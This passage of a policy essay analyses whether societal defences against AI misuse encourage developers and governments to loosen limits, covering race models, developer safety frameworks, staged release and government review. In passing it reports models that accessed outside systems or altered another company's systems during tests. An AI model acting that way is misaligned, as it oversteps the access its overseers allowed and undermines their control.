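| A government spends instead of regulating | Officials cite defensive spending when they reject or drop a rule | They opposed the rule anyway |
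| Competitors turn safety into speed | They shorten testing or deploy stronger models after a safety advance | Rivalry would have sped them up anyway |

Loosening limits after defences improve can also be the right decision. Suppose releasing a model would bring society benefits of 40, including a profit of 8 for the developer, and the developer bears a tenth of any loss. If the expected loss is 100, the developer's share is 10, which exceeds its profit, so it withholds the model. If defences cut the expected loss to 60, its share falls to 6 and it releases the model, although society is 20 worse off. If they cut the expected loss to 30, it also releases the model, and society is 10 better off. Because the developer releases the model in both cases, telling justified loosening from moral hazard requires comparing the total benefits with the total expected loss that remains.

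Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, suggest a small-scale version of the first route. They study AI agents that carry out tasks for people, such as paying a deposit on a flat. They hypothesise that developers would put less effort into checking what the user wanted if software could easily reverse an agent's mistakes, but they offer no evidence that developers have done so.

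### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that partial safety measures can make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so if the friend gives it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

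Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they ask which premise a critic would reject.

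Whether delaying a failure reduces its damage depends on how fast defences improve. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. A safety measure that postpones the failure by two years then makes it four times as damaging. The delay reduces the eventual damage only if defences built in those two years prevent more than three-quarters of it. This calculation leaves out any good AI does in the meantime.

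Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Holists look beyond the first failure. They may hope that society will learn from it, or think that AI's benefits outweigh it. Mitigators accept that a failure will come but expect to limit the damage, so their reply is the closest to a defence of adaptation.

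Against the optimists, Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, but a powerful system can do damage without it. Even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, safety will sometimes fall behind for a while, and later lapses do more harm. They tell the holists who hope to learn from failure that the same reasoning applies to each new climb.

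They reply to the mitigators that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that nobody can undo a death. Mitigation may also make the date of failure less predictable, which matters if damage grows quickly. Suppose a failure in year one does 1 unit of damage, and the damage doubles with each year the failure is delayed. A failure certain to come in year three does 4 units. If it is equally likely to come in year one or year five, the average date is still year three, but the average damage is 8.5 units.

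However, they object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral drug, only if it encourages faster development of more powerful AI. This is a large concession, because most of the adaptation discussed so far is ordinary in this sense. Patching software or stockpiling masks therefore resembles handing over the chalk only if developers respond by building more powerful AI faster, and the argument can't show whether they will.

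The argument is also weaker for harms that happen repeatedly. If better defences prevent a hundred small attacks before a large one, they have done good even though the first attack to succeed is larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point. In their example, they agree that it is right to save a village from a terrorist even if he will go on to destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does.

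The climber's friend could also persuade her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues list restrictions on hardware and a ban on some AI research among the possible consequences of their argument. Someone who accepts the argument has at least as much reason to support limits on AI as to oppose safety measures.

### Races in which safety increases risk

The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them, from 0 to 1. A disaster gives both states −1, so each would rather lose the race than cause a disaster.

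Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but it may also lead states to switch from the weaker version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one 25 percent, and that states will switch once the powerful one's risk falls below 20 percent. If researchers cut that risk to 15 percent, the states switch and the danger triples from 5 to 15 percent. The switch makes everyone safer only if researchers cut the risk below 5 percent, for example to 4 percent.

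One of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which enmity between the states is fairly low, shows the same pattern. When the powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can also hold back, and both states use the weaker version if the other catches up.

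The formal result is narrower than the claim that safety research backfires. It applies only to two states that have drawn level, and only if the weaker version is safe enough and moderately effective. Under these conditions, there is a threshold for the powerful version's risk. Safety improvements that start below the threshold always make a disaster less likely, but an improvement that lowers the risk from above the threshold to just below it makes a disaster more likely. For states that are not level, the evidence comes from numerical calculations, not a proof. The result also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

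The public summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* limits the warning to competitors that are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Rivals already taking the greatest risks cannot respond to safety improvements by taking more, so the improvements help. Stafford and colleagues find this more likely when enmity is high.

The safety improvements in this model change the technology itself. Adaptation would instead reduce the harm a disaster does, and the model can be extended to cover that. The states care only about how bad each outcome is relative to the others, so halving the harm from a disaster affects their choices in the same way as doubling the enmity between them, provided that a disaster is still worse than losing. Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely and sometimes makes it more likely. Adaptation could therefore make disasters milder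 but more frequent. If it halved the harm from each disaster, total harm would rise only if disasters became more than twice as likely.

Companies may race for reasons that have little to do with safety, though. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months if they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

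In Gan's model, most of the added danger comes from the contest rather than from the companies' disregard for the risk they impose on one another. When racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over the order in which the two are removed, the figure is 65 percent. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under the common rule.

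In Gan's model, companies slow down only while an extra month of delay reduces the danger enough to justify falling behind. A defence that reduced the danger by itself could make each month of delay less valuable, which would give companies a reason to go faster. The model doesn't test whether companies use safety gains to move faster, because it holds each company's safety effort fixed.

People in a race may also respond more to their rivals than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. They responded mainly to their position, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a better defence would change their decisions less than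 a rival's lead would. But managers who answer to a board and regulators may behave differently from players in a simplified game.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for handling AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI published this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

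Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The main danger is that each company that weakens its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After one of its unreleased models accessed outside systems during internal tests, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. A rival's release, however, could lead OpenAI to loosen its requirements.

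Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also allows arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic decides that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

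Neither OpenAI's clause on rivals nor Anthropic's on marginal risk mentions society's defences. Those defences could still affect a decision indirectly. OpenAI might judge that weaker safeguards add little risk because hospitals are better protected, and Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risks. So far, though, the explicit grounds for loosening limits concern other developers.

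Anthropic's policy contains one plan for adaptation. For AI that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons, the company intends to write recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats, and to share them with policymakers. It also plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

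The clearest case of a developer loosening a commitment is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in earlier versions Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often couldn't say whether a model had crossed one. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in regulating AI. And a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, for which Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic did not list better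 defences elsewhere in society as a reason.

Competition was part of the explanation. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this has not yet happened.

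Gan's model supports part of that argument. When one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. But it still benefits somewhat, which counts against the stronger claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe. The model leaves out the safety research and political influence that Anthropic says it would lose by falling behind.

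Anthropic still promises, under certain conditions, to delay models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it makes no firm promise to do so in a close race against a rival without strong safety measures, which is probably when pausing would be hardest.

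The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old structure by making the future requirements weak enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the requirements' purpose.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Two months after limiting Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic was selling a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to customers around the world. If the patching done in those two months had persuaded Anthropic to widen access, this would be an example of adaptation leading a developer to loosen a restriction.

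Anthropic's stated condition for general release was robust safeguards against misuse, which suggests a different reason. That condition applies to the company's own product, so repairs made by others don't help meet it. In any case, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

Anthropic's logging of customers' use of Fable 5 also fits this explanation. But in June the company had said that the safeguards it wanted weren't ready. It had also said that it expected rivals to catch up within a year, so it also had a commercial reason to sell a strong model soon.

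Safeguards, patching and competition all changed during the same few months, so the order of events can't show how much each contributed. It would help to know whether Anthropic would have sold Fable 5 on the same terms without Project Glasswing, which internal records might show.

### Paying for other people's defences

A developer that pays for defences bears more of the cost of making its products safe, which should weaken moral hazard. The main worry is political, because officials may be slower to regulate a company that is helping hospitals and software maintainers, especially if the officials have no budget of their own for the work.

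Anthropic's funding for Project Glasswing can support either view. Anthropic's supporters can say that the company paid for defensive work while restricting the model, so the funding was not meant to win acceptance for a wider release. Critics can answer that most of the support was credit for using Anthropic's own model, which may turn some recipients into regular customers.

Kapoor and Narayanan observe that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which suggests why developers might prefer it to regulation. That preference would give a company a motive to fund defences as an alternative to limits, but it wouldn't show that the company had done so. Stronger evidence would be a company citing its grants for defences when it lobbied against a rule, or legislators citing those grants as their reason for dropping one.

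The US government's record doesn't fit the second route well either. In 2025 it withdrew its DNA screening requirement while federal regulation of AI was making little progress, so it was neglecting both a defence and a restriction. In June 2026, only two months after Project Glasswing began, it briefly imposed controls on Anthropic's newest models. Neither decision shows that defensive work made officials more relaxed.

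### Whether defensive work strengthens the case for limits

Work on defences could instead increase support for tighter limits. A patching campaign shows how many flaws a model can find, and a drill may reveal that a hospital can't operate without its computers. Findings like these might persuade people who had thought the danger was remote.

Several events in 2026 are consistent with defensive work increasing support for limits. After defenders began using Mythos Preview, the United States imposed its June controls, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, and China proposed export controls. But this sequence may be a coincidence. The July attack on Hugging Face came before the last two events, and rivalry between the United States and China gave both governments another reason to act.

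Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that evidence of danger doesn't automatically persuade people. The company had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, its test results would help convince other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

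Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards to its own models. It also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies within months, and with informing laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those are cases of one company's restrictions encouraging others, so they don't show how work on society's defences would affect restrictions.

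A government could test more directly whether defensive work changes support for AI limits. Before a vote on limits, it could brief a randomly chosen half of the legislators on the results of a cyberattack drill, then compare the two groups' support. The effect would probably depend on those results. Legislators might see less need for limits if they learned that a power company had restored supply within an hour, but might want more limits if it had taken a week.

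## Making release depend on measured defences

A government or developer could promise to loosen a limit on an AI capability once tests show that society's defences have reached a stated level. Under such a rule, spending money on defences or letting time pass would not be enough. Defenders have had money and time since Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, yet the backlog of reported open-source flaws without a known patch roughly tripled between May and November.

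The table shows what the rule would have to specify, using invented thresholds.

| Part of the rule | Example for a model that finds and exploits software flaws |
|---|---|
| Capability covered | Breaking into ordinary company networks without expert help |
| Measure of readiness | Testers using the model can break into at most 1 percent of hospitals, and at most 1 percent of water companies |
| Verifier | A public body that neither developers nor operators pay |
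| Access that follows | Hosted access widens from selected defenders to all verified security staff, then to the public with monitoring |
| If defences fall behind | Access returns to the previous step until operators pass a new test |

Officials need to define the capability narrowly because a country may be ready for one danger long before another. They also need to choose the measure in advance. Otherwise, under pressure to approve a release, they could pick whichever figure had improved.

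A suitable verifier may be hard to find. In the United States the obvious candidate is CAISI, which already tests models. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the centre as having no permanent leader, no longer publishing its research, and now reporting informally to a White House office. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's.

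Someone would also have to test the defences of hospitals and water companies, and that testing is closer to the work of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. A Senate spending proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, but that money is for civilian federal agencies.

### Measures for software

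Suppose 1,000 operators run a vulnerable system and 90 percent have installed the patch. An attacker who targets 20 operators a month at random will hit about 2 that are still exposed. An attacker who can find the 100 unpatched operators will break into 20 a month for five months, as many as if nobody had patched. Patching 90 of those 100 operators beforehand would prevent 90 of the break-ins.

Averages can also hide who is exposed, since all 100 of those exposed might be hospitals. If 90 operators patch in 2 days and 10 take 200 days, the average patching time is about 22 days, which describes neither group. Counting the operators still exposed in each essential service is more useful.

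That count covers only known flaws, though, and a new model may find others. Independent testers could measure defences more directly by using the model to attack randomly chosen operators, with their permission. If the testers fail to break into any of 60 hospitals, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all hospitals are vulnerable to the same attacks. In a country with 5,000 hospitals, that could still leave about 240 exposed. To bring the figure below 1 percent, the testers would have to try about 300 hospitals without success. Hospitals that agree to a test may also be better protected than those that refuse.

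### Measures for biology

Officials would have to test each part of a country's pandemic defences separately, because they can't start a pandemic to test the whole system. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to set up DNA screening, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment before a dangerous model arrives, because these take so long to build.

Averages are misleading here too, because a buyer refused by 95 of 100 DNA companies can still try the other five. The next table lists suggested measures for both fields.

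| Defence | Figure that can mislead | More useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Share of flaws with a patch | Number of exposed operators in each essential service |
| Recovery from a cyberattack | Share of hospitals with backups | Hours needed to restore care in an unannounced drill |
| DNA screening | Share of companies that say they screen | Number of companies that fill a disguised test order |
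| Disease surveillance | Number of monitoring sites | Days taken to detect a simulated outbreak |
| Protective equipment | Masks bought | Days of supply in the worst-stocked region |

These tests would predict the result of a real biological attack less well than a trial break-in predicts that of a cyberattack. Because a mistake could also kill far more people, limits on dangerous biology may have to stay in place long after limits on security work have loosened.

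### A higher standard for publishing weights

The AI company Thinking Machines has published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how access to more dangerous models could widen in steps. Selected defenders would first use a hosted model. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the provider's computers, and later the public could use it under monitoring. The provider might then publish the weights, but not automatically. Before publishing them, it can withdraw access, although it can't take back an exploit that someone has already written.

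Suppose wide access would bring net benefits of 10 a month for two years if defences hold, and net harm of 30 a month if they don't. If the provider of a hosted model needs two months to notice the harm and withdraw access, wide access risks a harm of 60 for a benefit of 240, so it is worthwhile if the chance that defences hold is above 20 percent. With public weights, the harm could continue for the full two years and reach 720, so the chance has to be above 75 percent.

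Even above 75 percent, the developer would do better to host the model for two months and release the weights only if defences held, unless open weights have benefits that hosted access can't provide. A trial period is less reassuring for dangers like an engineered epidemic, because the first failure could do most of the damage.

The standard for releasing weights also has to cover every dangerous capability in the model and assume that attackers will remove its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that this could make the threshold prohibitively high. Correcting the weights after release is little help. Microsoft and Nvidia warn, in guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that retrained weights may reach users more slowly than new threats do.

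To test its models without safeguards, Thinking Machines trained versions to comply with harmful requests. It published its models' weights because the results were comparable to those of existing open-weight models. This test measures marginal risk, so a developer can pass it even if hospitals are badly protected. The company wants later release decisions to depend partly on society's readiness, but concedes that it has not settled how to measure that readiness.

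There may be an option between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. A single leak could make those weights public, so the standard for restricted release would have to be nearly as high as for full publication.

### Programmes for verified defenders

OpenAI introduced its Daybreak programme in May 2026, shortly after Project Glasswing began. Defenders apply for access, and since August the programme has had two tiers. According to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026), Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards changed to allow defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research.

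Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a new model in the Red tier, can find unknown flaws and develop chains of exploits. OpenAI designed it to refuse fewer risky requests. Partners such as IBM and Cloudflare use Daybreak's models to protect their customers, which could help organisations without their own security staff.

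In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. This may improve defences a good deal, but the sum only shows how much OpenAI is contributing, and OpenAI grants access based on who the defenders are and what work they do rather than how strong their defences are. To measure the programme's effect, OpenAI could offer places to a random half of eligible hospitals and pay outsiders to test the defences of both groups a year later.

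### Government review before release

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary review. Developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials help choose those partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities.

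The same order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse's records could supply much of the data for a readiness rule, but the order doesn't connect them to the release of any model.

The government finalised the framework's details in August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it exempts open-weight models. If so, the releases that are hardest to reverse get the least scrutiny. Tech Policy Press objects that Meta could avoid review of Muse Spark 1.2 by planning to publish its weights, even though an earlier, closed version altered another company's systems during a test.

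Two members of Congress introduced a mandatory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally require developers to follow the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

In June, OpenAI proposed a mandatory review with a similar deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI's reviewer couldn't block a release even if it finished on time, whereas Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block or reverse one. All of these reviews focus on the model, so officials could complete one without learning whether any water company was ready.

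Sexton (2026) comes somewhat closer to a readiness rule in *Check Before Launch*, which proposes that defenders of critical infrastructure get models first and that decisions to block or release a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible. But Sexton does not say how much better protected those defenders must be before everyone else gets access.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open weights

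AI companies want to cooperate against security threats, including foreign rivals that copy their models through distillation, but antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't confidently allow researchers to contact their counterparts at other companies.

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed that companies claiming protection from antitrust law commit in return to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The aim is largely to give developers an American alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026.

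A model would have to pass the evaluation before release, even if its scheduled date had arrived. But passing wouldn't necessarily show that defenders are ready for the model, and a promised schedule could put pressure on the evaluators. The Manhattan Institute itself expects only a narrow range of models to be strong enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to companies' intellectual property.

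| Arrangement | What widens access | Does it depend on measured defences? |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak | OpenAI approves a defender | No |
| White House framework | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | No, judging by the order |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review, or a missed deadline | No |
| Manhattan Institute proposal | A schedule and a passed evaluation | Only if evaluators include them |
| Thinking Machines' staged release | Evidence about the model and society's readiness | In principle, but without a settled measure |

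### Liability, insurance and levies

Making developers pay for the harm their models cause would give them some reason to check defences before a release, because better-protected hospitals would lower their expected bill. But that incentive would be too small for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer has $50 billion. The expected loss is $10 billion, of which the developer would bear at most $500 million. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society but at most $250 million to the developer. Victims might also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer.

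Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims, but it would also create moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, make them pay part of each claim or refuse to cover them.

Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but others have failed to control moral hazard, underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to hide information. The car insurance study mentioned earlier also linked insurance to a large rise in traffic deaths.

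Trout thinks insurance could reduce harm from frontier AI if lawmakers required cover for catastrophes but not for routine losses. Trout favours a specialised insurer, ideally one that the major developers own together, since each would then have a reason to watch the others. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

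A levy would charge developers before any harm occurred. A flat levy would not discourage dangerous releases, while a levy equal to the whole expected loss could discourage good ones, because developers receive only part of the benefits. In the previous section's example, a release brings society benefits of 40, including a profit of 8 for the developer, which bears a tenth of any loss. With a levy of another tenth of the expected loss, the developer would withhold the model if the expected loss were 60, because its cost of 12 would exceed its profit. If the expected loss were 30, its cost would be 6 and it would release the model. Both decisions leave society better off, since the benefits of 40 are less than 60 but more than 30. If the developer had to bear the entire loss of 30, it would withhold the model even though society would gain from its release.

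To set such a levy, a government would have to estimate the expected loss, so it would need many of the same tests as a readiness rule. It could also use those tests to judge any defences the levy paid for.

### If the standard is never met

Some hospital equipment will never get another update, so a rule that delayed a model's release until every machine was patched would amount to a permanent ban. Operators who expect little benefit from the model may also see no reason to hurry. Officials can avoid part of this problem by allowing release while a set number of machines remain unprotected, and by counting an old machine as protected if attackers can't reach it.

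A fixed expiry date would add pressure to act. For example, a limit could lapse after twelve months unless the authority published test results showing that defences were still inadequate and explained what it was doing to improve them. Defenders would know they had limited time, as they do with disclosure deadlines for software flaws.

If a restriction simply ended on its expiry date, release would again depend on the calendar rather than on measured defences. For a hosted model, access could instead expand on that date by one monitored step, which the provider could reverse. Weights could remain unpublished by default, but the authority would have to give its reasons and let the developer appeal.

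### Capture by large developers

Large companies could shape the standard to suit themselves. Khan notes that under OpenAI's plan, the government would develop its test methods with the companies being tested, and that the cost of audits and evaluations could keep startups out. Sexton warns that private auditors paid by AI companies could become rubber stamps. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to government rules that favour one kind of model, and notes that leaders of closed-model companies describe their open competitors as inherently risky.

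Industry may find it harder to capture a process that measures society's defences than one that approves models one at a time. If tests show that hospitals can withstand a given capability, the result applies to a startup's hosted model as much as to OpenAI's. Publicly funding the tests and publishing the results would also help prevent capture.

A higher standard for weights would still mainly affect open-weight developers, so officials should state how much higher it is and why. Published thresholds would also make arbitrary decisions easier to challenge. Sexton notes that when the US government lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models, it didn't explain what had changed to make the models safe.

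### When a rival releases first

A readiness rule can't stop a company in another country from publishing an equivalent model. Once that happens, limiting the hosted version may mainly hold back defenders. The rule could therefore loosen the limit early if independent testers confirm that a public model with its safeguards removed is equally capable.

This exception should cover only the capability that has already spread. If it also covered the developer's next, stronger model, each release abroad would be a reason to abandon the rule. Measuring defences would still be useful after a rival's release, because a government that knew which hospitals remained exposed could help them first.

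Developers would have an incentive to claim that a rival had caught up. When estimates conflict, as they did for GLM-5.3, a developer could cite whichever one favoured release unless someone independent had to decide between them.
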